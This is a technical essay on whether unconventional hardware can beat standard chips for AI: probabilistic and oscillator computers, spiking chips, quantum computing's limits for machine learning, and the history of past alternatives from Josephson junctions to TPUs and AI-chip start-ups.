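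In October 2026 a team in Singapore and Taiwan built a probabilistic computer whose basic units can take any value in a range instead of only two values. Chao, Tu and colleagues report in *First hardware demonstration of a continuous-state probabilistic computer with programmable energy-defined sampling* (2026) that it factored 4,891 into 67 and 73 about 33,000 times as fast as the software they compared it with.

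Most of the speedup came from describing the problem differently. The baseline used 133 binary variables, and the new method uses two continuous ones. That made it about 3,000 times as fast on the same ordinary processor, and moving it to an FPGA made it another 11 times as fast. Another standard method took about as long as one version of the new method on that processor, and a specialised method was faster. On tasks such as recovering a damaged image from memory, the FPGA was slower than the processor, taking 0.77 milliseconds instead of 0.09 in one case. The FPGA gets its randomness from a digital generator, and Chao and colleagues leave physical noise for later work. They compare time but not energy, so we can learn little from the result about operations per joule.

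### Coupled oscillators and Un-0

An oscillator repeats a cycle, and its phase is its position in that cycle. A chip can make one from a ring with an odd number of inverters. Each inverter reverses its input, so the signal contradicts itself every time it comes round and the ring never settles. When two oscillators are connected, each pulls on the other's phase. The Kuramoto model describes this pull:

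rate of change of θᵢ = ωᵢ + Σ *K*ᵢⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ),

where θ is an oscillator's phase, ω is its natural speed and *K* is the strength of a connection. Take two oscillators whose natural speeds differ by 1 radian per second, with *K* = 1 in both directions. The gap φ between them changes at a rate of 1 − 2 sin φ. It stops changing when sin φ = ½, so the faster one ends up 30 degrees ahead. Different connections would lead to a different angle, and a large network with suitable connections can settle into a pattern that represents an image.

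*Un-0*, Unconventional AI's page for the model it released in June 2026, describes this process. The oscillators start at random phases and follow the equation until they reach phases that a decoder turns into a picture. One version of the model makes 32 × 32 pixel CIFAR-10 pictures, and the other makes 64 × 64 pixel pictures in the categories of ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs.

So far, Un-0 runs only as software on ordinary chips. A digital chip has to recalculate every sine at each small time step, while physical oscillators would follow the equation without arithmetic. They should therefore use less energy, and the founder, Naveen Rao, thinks the reduction could reach a factor of 1,000. The Next Web's *Unconventional AI releases its first model, built on an oscillator architecture* calls that figure a theoretical projection and notes that the company had not built a chip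 or given a date for one. The article names no GPU, precision or batch size for the comparison. The oscillators would draw power for as long as they run, and the decoder and phase-reading circuits would add to the total.

The Next Web also reports that Un-0's pictures are comparable to those of leading systems such as Stable Diffusion, but Stable Diffusion's first version made pictures of 512 × 512 pixels, 64 times as many pixels as in those from the larger version of Un-0. The release is good evidence that simulated oscillators can generate small images, but it contains no evidence about energy use.

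### Spiking chips

In a spiking chip, neurons communicate through brief pulses. Each neuron adds up the pulses it receives, gradually leaks the stored total, and sends a pulse when the total passes a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1, each incoming pulse adds 0.4, and a tenth of the total leaks away between steps. The total is 0.4 after one pulse, 0.76 after two and 1.08 after three, so the neuron fires and resets to zero. A neuron that receives no pulses has no calculation to do. Engineers call these chips neuromorphic because the brain works in a similar way.

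The savings depend on most neurons staying silent. According to Katti and colleagues, IBM's TrueNorth, a 28 nm chip from 2014, handles 26 billion pulses per second at its connections on 65 milliwatts, or 2.5 pJ per pulse. A B300 uses 0.2 pJ for a 4-bit multiplication and addition at its peak, so a TrueNorth connection would have to be active less than about 8 percent of the time to use less energy. When serving a single user, though, the GPU also uses about 27 pJ to fetch the weight, while TrueNorth keeps its weights beside the neurons. Much of the advantage of spiking chips therefore comes from in-memory computing, and it shrinks in the same way when a GPU serves many users at once.

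Newer spiking chips are more efficient than Nvidia's H100 GPU, but not by a wide margin. Katti and colleagues list 15 trillion operations per joule for Intel's Loihi 2 and 6.4 trillion for SpiNNaker2, which is on sale, compared with 5.65 trillion for the H100. The H100 figure is its 8-bit peak with sparsity; without it, Loihi 2's lead would be about fivefold. Nvidia's B300 already reaches 10 trillion at 4 bits. Peak figures can understate the efficiency of a spiking chip that leaves most of its neurons idle, but only if the model produces few spikes and gives equally good answers.

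The strongest demonstrations are outside data centres. Engineers have used the first Loihi chip to steer an insect-sized drone from camera images, and a SpiNNaker system to find routes through vegetation with a method modelled on ants. Such devices handle one stream of data, must respond at once and run on small batteries. Katti and colleagues think large installations of these chips alongside Nvidia's GPUs are unlikely in the near term. Spiking networks are hard to train, their software is immature, and the chips lack the batching that data centres rely on. Most of the chips also run models trained on GPUs.

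### Redesigning models for new hardware

Supporters of these chips argue that it is unfair to judge them on models designed for GPUs. Jelinčič and colleagues point out that engineers built GPUs for graphics and discovered by accident that they suited neural networks. Researchers then developed the models that ran best on them. With different hardware, they might have found different and perhaps more efficient models. Extropic's *Thermodynamic Computing From Zero to One* (2025) gives a physical reason to look for them. A model that needs only short connections would save much of the energy that chips use to charge wires. The company doesn't expect better manufacturing to reduce that energy much in the next decade.

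The history of AI chips supports part of this argument. Developers have already changed their models to suit 4-bit arithmetic, and mixture-of-experts models use only a fraction of their weights for each token. Those changes spread because full-size versions of the redesigned models performed nearly as well as the originals.

There is no such evidence yet for p-bits or oscillators, and small tasks are a poor guide to performance on large ones. Jelinčič and colleagues note that autoencoders compete well on small image datasets but fall behind on larger ones. Their networks sometimes got worse as they grew, unless each p-bit also had more connections or more time to mix. More connections mean longer wires, and more time means more updates, so both reduce the energy saving. They call it naive to expect that wiring chosen for efficiency will also suit complex data.

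Extropic has begun to test how its approach scales. It used GPUs to train transformers with 4 to 128 inputs per neuron, and found that ordinary, fully connected models made better use of each operation. But an operation on Z1 should use far less energy, so Z1 would have the advantage if the number of extra operations grows more slowly with model size than the energy saved. The experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOPs of training, while the largest language models have used more than 10²⁵, at least ten million times as many.

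Researchers could close most of that gap without a new chip, because they can train a sparse model on a GPU and measure its quality, as Extropic has done on a small scale. As evidence for 4-bit training, Nvidia trained a model with 12 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens. A sparse or oscillator-based model that performed competitively at that size would be much stronger evidence than another energy estimate for small images.

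## What quantum computers could add

Quantum computers can't simply take over from today's chips once transistors stop shrinking, because they are faster only on problems that they can solve in enormously fewer steps. Breaking codes and simulating molecules are such problems, but nobody has found a comparable saving for the matrix multiplications that make up most of AI. By an optimistic estimate, a future quantum computer with 10,000 error-corrected qubits would perform about 10,500 16-bit multiplications per second, while Nvidia's A100, a GPU from 2020, performs 195 trillion. The strongest recent result for AI-like tasks saves memory rather than time, and it needs several times more error-corrected qubits than engineers have built.

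### What a qubit does

A qubit is a physical system, such as a trapped ion or a tiny superconducting circuit, that can hold a 0, a 1 or a combination of the two. Two numbers called amplitudes, one for 0 and one for 1, describe the combination. The square of each amplitude is the probability that measuring the qubit gives that value. The superconducting logic described earlier holds ordinary 0s and 1s, so it is not quantum computing.

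A p-bit also gives random results, but a qubit has amplitudes, which, unlike probabilities, can be negative and cancel each other. One common quantum gate turns a 0 into amplitudes of 0.71 for 0 and 0.71 for 1, and turns a 1 into 0.71 for 0 and −0.71 for 1. After one such gate, a qubit that started at 0 is equally likely to give either result. After a second gate, the two paths that lead to 0 have amplitudes of 0.5 and 0.5, which add up to 1, while the two paths that lead to 1 have 0.5 and −0.5, which cancel. The qubit is then certain to give 0, whereas tossing a coin a second time leaves the result just as random.

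A quantum computer with *n* qubits has 2ⁿ amplitudes, one for every string of *n* bits, and it can apply a calculation to all of them at once. But a measurement returns only one string, at random. The program has to make the wrong answers cancel before the measurement, and it can do this efficiently only if the problem has a suitable pattern.

Factoring has a pattern that a quantum computer can use. Divide the powers of 2 by 15, for example, and the remainders are 1, 2, 4, 8, 1, 2, 4, 8, repeating every four steps. Raising 2 to half of four gives 2² = 4, and the numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, the factors of 15. For a number with hundreds of digits, there is no known fast way for an ordinary computer to find how often the remainders repeat. Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a quantum computer can find this exponentially faster. For a search with no pattern, the best quantum method is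 Grover's algorithm, which needs about √*N* steps to search *N* items, a quadratic speed-up.

### A break-even calculation

The estimate of 10,500 multiplications per second comes from *Disentangling Hype from Practicality* (Hoefler, Häner and Troyer, 2023), which assumes that one error-corrected operation takes 10 microseconds. A 16-bit multiplication takes 200 of these operations in a row, or 2 milliseconds. The machine's 10,000 qubits have room for 21 multipliers, so it performs 21 / 0.002 = 10,500 per second. The estimate leaves out several other overheads, which favours the quantum computer.

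Suppose a problem takes *N* steps on a quantum computer and *N*² on a GPU, with one multiplication per step. The two take equally long when

*N* / 10,500 = *N*² / 195 trillion,

which gives *N* ≈ 19 billion. At that size, both machines need about 20 days. The table shows the time to search different numbers of items on these assumptions. The last column is for a problem where the speed-up is exponential and the number of steps is log₂ of the number of items.

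| Items | A100 | Quantum, quadratic speed-up | Quantum, exponential speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹² | 5 milliseconds | 95 seconds | 4 milliseconds |
| 10¹⁸ | 1.4 hours | 26 hours | 6 milliseconds |
| 3.4 × 10²⁰ | 20 days | 20 days | 7 milliseconds |
| 10²⁴ | 160 years | 3 years | 8 milliseconds |

Realistic problems need more than one multiplication per step. If checking each item takes 1,000 multiplications, the break-even time rises from 20 days to 56 years. It rises just as much if the quantum computer is compared with 1,000 GPUs instead of one. Hoefler and colleagues conclude that, to be useful, quantum algorithms need at least a cubic or quartic speed-up, and preferably an exponential one.

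Newer GPUs have lengthened the break-even time. The B300 performs 2,500 trillion 16-bit FLOPs per second. Hoefler and colleagues count one multiplication and one addition together as a single operation, so by their count it performs 1,250 trillion operations per second. Against that chip, the break-even time rises from 20 days to about 130.

Better quantum algorithms could bring a practical advantage closer. In *Practical advantage beyond the quadratic speedup limit with fully-quantum walks*, Incudini and Mazzola (2026) studied sampling from a Boltzmann distribution, the task that p-bits perform. They estimated that, with error correction included, a quantum computer with a standard quadratic speed-up would overtake a specialised digital chip only after about 1,000 years. With their new method, which has roughly a sixth-power speed-up, it would do so in less than a day. Both estimates assume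 very fast quantum hardware, with physical operations of 20 nanoseconds, and extrapolate from simulations of no more than about ten variables. The comparison also leaves out some of the best classical techniques, such as running many linked copies of the system at different temperatures.

The gap is larger when measured in operations per dollar. *Quantum Deep Learning Still Needs a Quantum Leap* (Gundlach, Kukina and colleagues, 2025) estimates from rental prices that a dollar buys about 10¹⁸ operations on an H100 and 10⁵ error-corrected operations on a quantum computer, a ratio of 10¹³. At those prices, Grover's algorithm breaks even at 10²⁶ items, where a search would cost about $100 million on either machine. Developers could in principle use Grover's algorithm to choose a model's training settings, but the largest such search that Gundlach and colleagues know of tried several hundred.

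Neither study compares energy use, but the speeds suggest that a quantum computer would use far more energy per operation than an H100, which uses 0.7 picojoules per 16-bit operation. To match that at 10,500 operations per second, a quantum computer would have to run on about 7 billionths of a watt, far less than its refrigerator or lasers need.

Quantum computers save too few steps on matrix multiplication to make up for this. Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes about *n*³ multiplications by the usual method and roughly *n*² steps by a quantum one, or more if the answer has to be precise. For *n* = 4,096, the quantum computer needs at most 4,096 times fewer steps, but each requires 10¹³ times the resources. Classical computers can also do better than *n*³ in theory. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, reports OpenAI's proof that the best possible exponent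 is exactly 9/4. Compared with a classical method that achieves this exponent, the quantum computer would need only about 4,096^(1/4) = 8 times fewer steps at this size.

### Loading data and reading answers

A quantum computer would also be slow to read a model's weights. Hoefler and colleagues assume an input rate of 1 gigabit per second for their future machine, compared with 10,000 gigabits per second for an A100 GPU. A model with 70 billion 4-bit weights takes up 280 gigabits, so reading it once would take the quantum computer almost five minutes and the GPU 28 milliseconds.

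Many proposed algorithms avoid this step by assuming a quantum random access memory (QRAM), which can return many stored items in superposition. In the leading design, each request activates only a few components, and their number grows roughly with the logarithm of the memory's size. But the memory still needs a component for every item, and correcting errors in all of them would cancel the benefit of activating only a few. *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues, 2026) adds that the ordinary processors needed to keep a QRAM running could often solve the problem themselves.

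Getting the answer out is just as hard. HHL, the best-known quantum algorithm for linear equations, can solve a suitable system with *N* unknowns in a number of steps that grows only as a power of log *N*. But the solution is stored in the amplitudes of a quantum state, and each measurement returns only log₂ *N* bits, so reading all *N* values takes at least about *N* runs. HHL is useful for finding one property of the solution, such as an average, but each layer of a neural network needs all the numbers from the layer before.

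### Classical algorithms that caught up

Several quantum machine-learning algorithms lost their exponential advantage when researchers gave ordinary computers equally convenient access to the data. Ewin Tang showed this in 2019 for recommendation systems, which predict what a customer will like. Tang later reached a similar conclusion about principal component analysis, which finds the main directions in which data vary. According to that paper's title, as listed in *When AI meets quantum information*, the quantum speed-up comes from assumptions about how the data are prepared.

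The trick is sampling. If a quantum computer holds a list of numbers *x* as amplitudes, measuring it returns position *i* with a probability proportional to *x*ᵢ². An ordinary computer can draw the same samples from a suitably organised memory and use them to estimate sums. Take *x* = (3, 4) and *y* = (1, 2), whose product is 3 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 11. The squares of *x* add up to 25, so the computer picks the first position with probability 9/25 and the second with 16/25. Each time it records 25 × *y*ᵢ/*x*ᵢ, which is 8.33 or 12.5. The average is

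9/25 × 8.33 + 16/25 × 12.5 = 11.

The number of samples needed depends on the required accuracy and the size of the values in the two lists, not directly on the lists' length. Tang's algorithms extend this idea to large matrices with a simple underlying structure. A smaller quantum speed-up can remain, but a small one isn't enough according to the break-even calculation.

### The Aaronson-Ambainis theorem

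In November 2026, an AI system at the start-up Physical Superintelligence (PSI) proved a theorem that limits where exponential quantum speed-ups can exist. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had conjectured it in the late 2000s. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) explains the theorem by counting "looks", the times a computer reads its input. An ordinary computer reads one bit per look, while a quantum computer can spread a look over many positions in the input.

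Suppose a quantum computer answers a yes-or-no question about a string of bits using *T* looks. The theorem says that for most strings, an ordinary computer can closely estimate the quantum computer's probability of answering yes, using a number of looks that grows no faster than a fixed power of *T*. The argument has three steps:

1. An earlier result shows that the probability of a yes is a polynomial in the input bits, with a degree of at most 2*T*.
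2. The new theorem shows that if this polynomial varies much, at least one bit has a substantial influence on it, however long the string is.
3. The ordinary computer reads that bit, substitutes its value and repeats the process until the polynomial is nearly constant.

In PSI's example, the probability is 0.1 + 0.5*x*₄ + 0.2*x*₁*x*₂ + 0.1*x*₃. It ranges from 0.1 to 0.9, but once the computer has read *x*₄, the remaining bits can change it by at most 0.3.

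Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, argues that the theorem rules out only a kind of speed-up that most experts already doubted, in reply to commentators who took it to mean the end of quantum computing. Shor's algorithm is unaffected because its input has a repeating pattern, and simulations of molecules generally don't work by looking up an input. Exponential speed-ups remain possible on random inputs when the task is to find something rather than answer yes or no. Quadratic speed-ups also remain possible, because the theorem allows the ordinary computer a number of lookups that is a power of *T*. Text and images are far from random, so the theorem doesn't exclude a quantum advantage in AI, but an exponential one on yes-or-no questions would have to exploit some pattern in the data.

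### The strongest case for quantum machine learning

Zhao and colleagues found a way to process ordinary data without QRAM. They proved that a small quantum computer can classify data, find its main directions of variation and solve linear equations using exponentially less memory than any classical machine that processes the same stream of samples. The proof relies on no unproven assumptions about which problems are hard.

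Their method uses each sample to rotate the qubits slightly, then discards the sample. Suppose each of *N* items is labeled 0 or 1 and appears about 1,000 times in the stream. Whenever an item labeled 1 appears, the computer rotates that item's amplitude by 0.18 degrees. After 1,000 appearances, the rotations add up to 180 degrees, which flips the amplitude's sign. The pattern of signs then encodes the whole data set. An algorithm that queries the data *Q* times needs *Q*² times as many samples, so the method suits algorithms that make few queries.

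In simulations on film reviews and on the gene activity of single cells, fewer than 60 error-corrected qubits matched classical methods that needed 10,000 to a million times as much memory. But a million times 60 is only 60 million numbers, which at 32 bits each take up 240 megabytes, less than a thousandth of a B300's memory. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a classical computer with enough memory would take a comparable number of steps and may be faster in practice. A practical advantage would therefore need a stream of data too large to store, such as the output of a particle collider. The text used to train language models can be stored easily, since 10 trillion tokens fit on a few hard disks. The proofs also cover only fairly simple statistical methods, not the training of large neural networks.

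Quantum computers have a clearer advantage when the data are quantum, such as the states of molecules in an experiment. The computer can take in these states directly, which avoids the loading problem. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2022 result that quantum computers can learn from such experiments with exponentially fewer repetitions. *Evidence of Quantum Machine Learning Advantage with Tens of Noisy Qubits* (2026) makes a case for an advantage on small machines without full error correction. Such learning could help AI models used in physics and chemistry, but Gundlach and colleagues see no clear way to extend the advantage to language or images.

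### How far error-corrected machines have come

Physical qubits make too many errors for long calculations, so engineers combine several into one error-corrected, or logical, qubit. Repeated checks detect errors without revealing the stored value, and a control system corrects them. In *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers*, Proctor, Hart and colleagues (2026) measured the largest standard circuit that each of several leading machines could run successfully.

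| Machine | Largest circuit, in operations | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Google Willow, physical qubits | 216 | 20 million |
| IBM Boston, physical qubits | 204 | 310,000 |
| Quantinuum Helios, physical qubits | 1,504 | 303 |
| Quantinuum Helios, logical qubits | 40 | 4.9 |
| Needed to break RSA-2048 encryption in five days | 250 million | 5,700 |

Helios still runs larger circuits without error correction than with it. But physical qubits alone are unlikely to be enough. Even if their scores kept doubling every 1.4 to 2.1 years, they would not reach the size needed for useful problems until 2050 to 2070. Error correction could bring that date forward, because once the hardware is good enough, adding physical qubits to each logical qubit lowers the error rate steeply.

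Recent progress has been quick. Hughes (2026), in *'A new record in quantum error correction'*, reports a record-low failure rate of 0.0005 percent on Helios. Even if every logical operation were that reliable, the 700 million main steps of the RSA calculation would produce about 3,500 errors. Quantinuum and JPMorganChase have run HHL and an optimisation algorithm on up to 12 error-corrected qubits, but Quantum.world's *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026* (2026) notes that the complete calculations were not fault-tolerant. Larger counts can be misleading because they may include logical qubits that only detect errors and can't correct them, such as the 30 that the company Infleqtion made from 80 atoms (Ivezic, 2026, *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection*).

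Even on tasks chosen to favour quantum computers, GPUs have repeatedly caught up. In 2019 a quantum processor took 200 seconds for a sampling task that was supposed to take a classical computer 10,000 years, and classical methods later produced better samples in less time. In July 2026 IBM and the University of Chicago announced a quantum advantage from a 15-minute run. Other researchers soon calculated the exact probabilities of its results on ordinary computers, and the experimenters posted a new circuit with the qubits arranged in a ring. *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments* (Qiu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) then reported that eight Nvidia H200 GPUs had sampled the new circuit in 864 seconds, compared with 870 for the quantum computer, and that their samples were closer to the ideal result. Qiu and colleagues attribute the circuit's weakness against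 classical simulation to its error checks, which pushed the hard-to-simulate operations towards the end of the circuit, where they add little to the classical computation.

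## How earlier alternatives to standard chips have fared

Ordinary silicon chips have overtaken most of the technologies meant to replace them, often before the new technology went on sale. Of ten well-known alternatives since the 1950s, only Google's first TPU clearly delivered a tenfold gain in operations per joule in large-scale use. Two others, from Groq and Cerebras, made AI answers much faster but have not been shown to save as much energy. Delay explains many of the failures. If a chip is designed to be 10 times as efficient as its rivals but takes five years to ship, and the rivals improve by 40 percent a year, it will be only about 1.9 times as efficient when it ships. AI tools have begun to shorten chip design, but not manufacturing.

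### Superconducting, gallium arsenide and optical computers

IBM tried twice to build a superconducting computer. The first attempt began in 1956 and used cryotrons, switches in which the magnetic field of one wire turns off the superconductivity of another. IBM aimed for a cycle time of 10 nanoseconds and soon had about 100 people on the project. But Gallagher, Harris and Ketchen (2012) recall in *Superconductivity at IBM* that some cryotrons were up to 100 times slower than expected, and that IBM never learned to make large circuits reliably. IBM gave up on this first attempt in 1965.

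The second attempt used Josephson junctions, pairs of superconductors separated by a very thin insulator, which switch much faster than transistors. Mody's *Between research and development* (2016) describes how IBM's project grew from one researcher in the mid-1960s to about 125 people and $20 million a year in the early 1980s. The US National Security Agency paid about a quarter of the cost, hoping for a machine that could break Soviet codes. In 1980 an internal study estimated that a Josephson chip might someday be three to six times as fast as a silicon chip that used the same power. Twelve of the 15 members of a review group voted to cancel the project, but a new director won it two more years. By 1983, according to Gallagher and colleagues, the expected lead over silicon at launch was only about threefold and likely to shrink. IBM ended the project that September.

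The switches themselves were fast. A signal took 13 picoseconds to pass through each gate in a chain of Josephson gates, which Gallagher and colleagues compare to silicon at the 90 nm node, which reached production in about 2003. But some gates failed to reset when the clock ran too fast, and IBM never managed to design a fast, reliable memory chip of even 4 kilobits. By about 1988 it had achieved the speed it wanted in a slightly larger memory chip made of ordinary silicon that ran at room temperature. At the rates Moore described, the number of components on a silicon chip grew more than 10,000-fold between 1965 and 1983. The Japanese government funded its own Josephson programme from 1981 to 1989, and Mody reports that it reached the same conclusion as IBM's.

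Gallium arsenide seemed easier, because it works at room temperature and electrons move through it several times faster than through silicon. COMPUTE! (1987), a home-computer magazine, reported that a gallium arsenide gate could have a hundredth of the delay of the equivalent silicon gate. But the material forms no good insulating oxide and conducts positive charges poorly, so engineers could not easily build the complementary pairs that make CMOS efficient. Its wafers were also small, brittle and expensive. The supercomputer designer Seymour Cray chose it anyway for the Cray-3, which he began in 1985. His company delivered one machine in 1993 and went bankrupt in 1995. Over those ten years, the number of transistors on a silicon chip grew about 32-fold at the pace of Moore's law. Gallium arsenide later found a large market in the radio circuits of mobile phones.

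Supporters of optical computers hoped for machines hundreds or thousands of times as fast as electronic ones. In 1990 Bell Labs demonstrated a digital optical processor that ran at one million cycles per second, while Intel's 486, on sale since 1989, ran at 25 million. Light beams pass through each other without interacting, so every optical switch needed some material or circuit that let one beam control another, and these were large and slow. By the end of 2000 Intel's Pentium 4 ran at 1.5 billion cycles per second, 60 times the 486's rate, and optical logic was still confined to laboratories.

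### Google's first TPU

Google's TPU succeeded with ordinary transistors. In 2013 Google projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, it would need twice as many data centres. It set out to build a chip with 10 times the performance per dollar of a GPU. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) reports that Google designed, built and installed the chip within 15 months. It was in service by 2015.

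They compared it with two processors in the same data centres, Intel's Haswell and Nvidia's K80 GPU, on six of Google's neural networks, which represented 95 percent of Google's inference demand. In the table, the lower end of each range counts the six networks equally, and the upper end weights them by how much Google used them.

| TPU's lead | Over Haswell | Over the K80 GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Speed per chip | 14.5 to 29× | 13 to 15× |
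| Performance per watt, without the host server | 41 to 83× | 25 to 29× |
| Performance per watt, with the host server | 17 to 34× | 14 to 16× |

The gain is more than tenfold even in the last row, which covers the complete server. Haswell, the Intel chip, mostly ran 32-bit programs, while the TPU used 8-bit numbers. Jouppi and colleagues estimate that 8-bit programs on Haswell would have reduced the TPU's 41- to 83-fold lead to 12- to 24-fold. The gain also varied greatly between tasks. The TPU ran one image network 71 times as fast as Haswell, but one of the language networks only 1.2 times as fast, no faster than the GPU.

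Response time mattered as much as arithmetic speed. One application had to answer within 7 milliseconds, which forced the K80 to use small batches and held it to 37 percent of its maximum output. Within the same limit, the TPU could reach 80 percent of its own maximum.

Nvidia closed much of the gap quickly. At its rated power, the TPU's peak was 1.23 trillion operations per joule, about 66 times that of the K80. Nvidia's P40, which went on sale in late 2016 with 8-bit arithmetic and a newer manufacturing process, reached 0.19 trillion. That cut the TPU's lead at peak to 6.5-fold within about two years of the TPU's introduction. Google kept an advantage by designing new TPUs, and it could do this because it was its own customer. It knew which networks the chip would run, wrote the software for them, and did not have to persuade anyone else to switch.

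### Five AI chip companies

The success of the TPU encouraged a wave of start-ups. The table follows five of them from an early claim to late 2026.

| Company | Early claim | Later result | Time from claim to volume | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphcore | 10 to 100× the speed of the fastest systems (2016) | Half the speed of an A100 per chip (2021) | Never reached it | Owned by SoftBank |
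| Groq | 8 trillion operations per joule (2017) | 2.5 to 3.5 trillion by specification; more than 2× the speed per user of rival services (2024) | About 7 years | Nvidia combines its chips with GPUs |
| Cerebras | One machine does the work of hundreds of GPUs (2019) | About 450 tokens per second for one user of a 70-billion-weight model (2024) | About 5 years | Supplies OpenAI |
| Mythic | Up to 10× less power than a GPU (2021) | No independent measurement | Not yet reached | Advertises 100×; next chip due in 2027 |
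| Lightmatter | 7× the inferences per joule of an A100 system (2021) | Peak about equal to an A100's (2025) | Never sold the processor in volume | Sells optical links |

Graphcore, a British company, took part in the MLPerf benchmark, so its result is the easiest to check. In December 2021, 16 of its chips trained the image network ResNet-50 in 28.3 minutes, while eight Nvidia A100s took 29.1. The two systems were about equally fast, so customers had little reason to abandon software that already worked on Nvidia's chips. Graphcore's revenue in 2022 was only $2.7 million, and SoftBank bought the company in 2024.

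Groq and Cerebras found their market after changing what they sold. Jonathan Ross, one of the TPU's designers, founded Groq in 2016 and first offered its chips to other companies. They became popular in 2024, when Groq rented them out through a service that answered unusually fast. Nvidia agreed to license Groq's technology at the end of 2025, reportedly for about $20 billion. Cerebras promoted its wafer-sized chip mainly for training at first and moved towards fast inference in 2024. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) lists Cerebras among OpenAI's suppliers. Both companies showed that customers will pay for operations per second for a single user, but we can't infer much about operations per joule from their success.

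Mythic, whose chips multiply inside analog flash memory, ran out of money in 2022 and restarted with new investors the next year. Its web page *Accelerate AI Innovation Today* advertises 120 trillion operations per joule and 100 times the performance per watt of a GPU at system level. If both figures describe the same comparison, the GPU performs 1.2 trillion operations per joule, which is less than half the H100's peak at 8 bits. Against the B300's 4-bit peak, the advantage would be 12-fold. Mythic describes its technology as available today but dates its next processor, the Vanguard M2, to 2027. In January 2026 it bought Videantis, a German company whose processors are already in millions of cars, so most of the Mythic chips now in use come from that acquisition.

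Lightmatter's 2025 results showed that its optical processor worked, but at 0.8 trillion operations per joule, it only matched the peak efficiency of a GPU from 2020. The company now concentrates on using light to carry data between other companies' chips, which avoids most of the conversions that made optical arithmetic inefficient.

### A rough base rate

The ten cases are IBM's two projects, gallium arsenide, digital optical computers, the TPU and the five companies. One succeeded, if success means at least a tenfold gain in operations per joule, measured in large-scale use. Three succeeded if a large gain in speed for one user also counts. With so few cases, the one-in-ten rate is very uncertain, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from below 1 percent to about 45 percent.

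The ten are also all famous cases, and including less famous projects could raise or lower the rate. Jouppi and colleagues mention SPERT-II, a 1995 workstation with a custom chip that ran neural networks 25 times as fast as a standard machine. Its makers deployed only 25 workstations.

The type of technology seems to predict success better than the overall average does. Six of the ten alternatives relied on new materials, analog circuits or light, and none has delivered its promised gain in large-scale computing. The other four rearranged ordinary digital transistors, and three found substantial use. A start-up with a new digital design therefore has better odds than one that must also invent a new kind of switch, though the possible gain from a new design is usually smaller.

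### Software, changing models and factories

A new chip starts with almost no software. Its makers have to write kernels, the small programs that carry out each step of a model, while Nvidia's customers can usually run a new model on the day of its release. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) point out in *OpenAI Jalapeño* that money alone doesn't solve the problem, since Meta's and Microsoft's chip programmes have struggled despite years of work.

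AI may be lowering this barrier. OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that engineers using the company's coding models got three open models that were not in the original production plan running well on its new chip within two months. For some parts of one model, the AI-written kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those written by human experts. If other companies can do the same, Nvidia's software will protect it less than it did against Graphcore.

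Models also change while engineers are designing a chip for them. At a leading computer-architecture conference in 2016, all nine papers on neural-network accelerators dealt with convolutional networks, the kind used for images. Jouppi and colleagues found that such networks made up only about 5 percent of Google's workload. Language models have since become much larger. The six networks in Google's test had between 5 and 100 million weights, so at 8 bits per weight, each would fit in the 230 megabytes of memory on Groq's first chip. At the same precision, a model with 550 billion weights, like Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, would need about 2,400 of those chips.

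Chip manufacturers favour large customers, who can reserve capacity on the newest process years ahead. Groq made its first chip on a 14 nm process when Nvidia was moving to 7 nm. By TSMC's figures, moving from its 16 nm to its 7 nm process improves operations per joule 2.2-fold, so a start-up one step behind needs a design about twice as efficient just to match its competitors. The problem is harder for chips made from new materials because no high-volume factory exists for them.

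### The moving baseline

Even a company that avoids these obstacles has to compete with the chips on sale when its product arrives, which will be better than those it started from. The remaining lead is

initial lead / (1 + rivals' yearly growth)^years.

For a 10-fold lead, five years and growth of 40 percent a year, this gives

10 / 1.4⁵ = 10 / 5.38 ≈ 1.9.

The design would need to start with a lead of about 54-fold to have a 10-fold lead after five years of 40 percent annual growth in standard chips' efficiency. The table shows what remains of a 10-fold lead at three growth rates from earlier sections: 8 percent for recent Nvidia chips at 16 bits, Stanford HAI's 26 percent, and Epoch AI's 40 percent.

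| Delay | Rivals improve 8% a year | Rivals improve 26% a year | Rivals improve 40% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 8.6× | 6.3× | 5.1× |
| 5 years | 6.8× | 3.1× | 1.9× |
| 8 years | 5.4× | 1.6× | 0.7× |

Slower progress in standard chips therefore helps the alternatives. IBM's Josephson project and the Cray-3 competed with silicon when it was improving unusually fast, so their failures may make today's alternatives look less promising than they are. The calculation also assumes that the new design does not change, but a company can adopt a newer process or number format until it sends the design to the factory.

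The efficiency of complete systems built on standard chips, though, can improve much faster than 40 percent a year. Nvidia claims that the GB300 delivers 50 times the throughput per megawatt of Hopper, Wccftech reports. By that figure, a start-up's chip designed to be 10 times as efficient as Hopper would be only one-fifth as efficient as the GB300 on the same workload.

### Can AI shorten the delay?

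OpenAI's Jalapeño, an inference chip developed with Broadcom, is the best-documented test so far. In June, OpenAI (2026) announced that it took nine months to go from initial design to tape-out, the point at which a finished design goes to the factory. ServeTheHome (2026), reporting from the Hot Chips conference, adds that the nine months began with the first RTL, the code that describes a chip's logic, so they exclude earlier planning. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months from the first hiring in mid-2024 to tape-out in November 2025.

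The longer figure should be compared with the two to three years that HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip* gives as the normal time from concept to tape-out. By that measure, OpenAI saved 8 to 20 months. If rivals improve 40 percent a year, arriving that much sooner makes a chip's lead 1.25 to 1.75 times as large.

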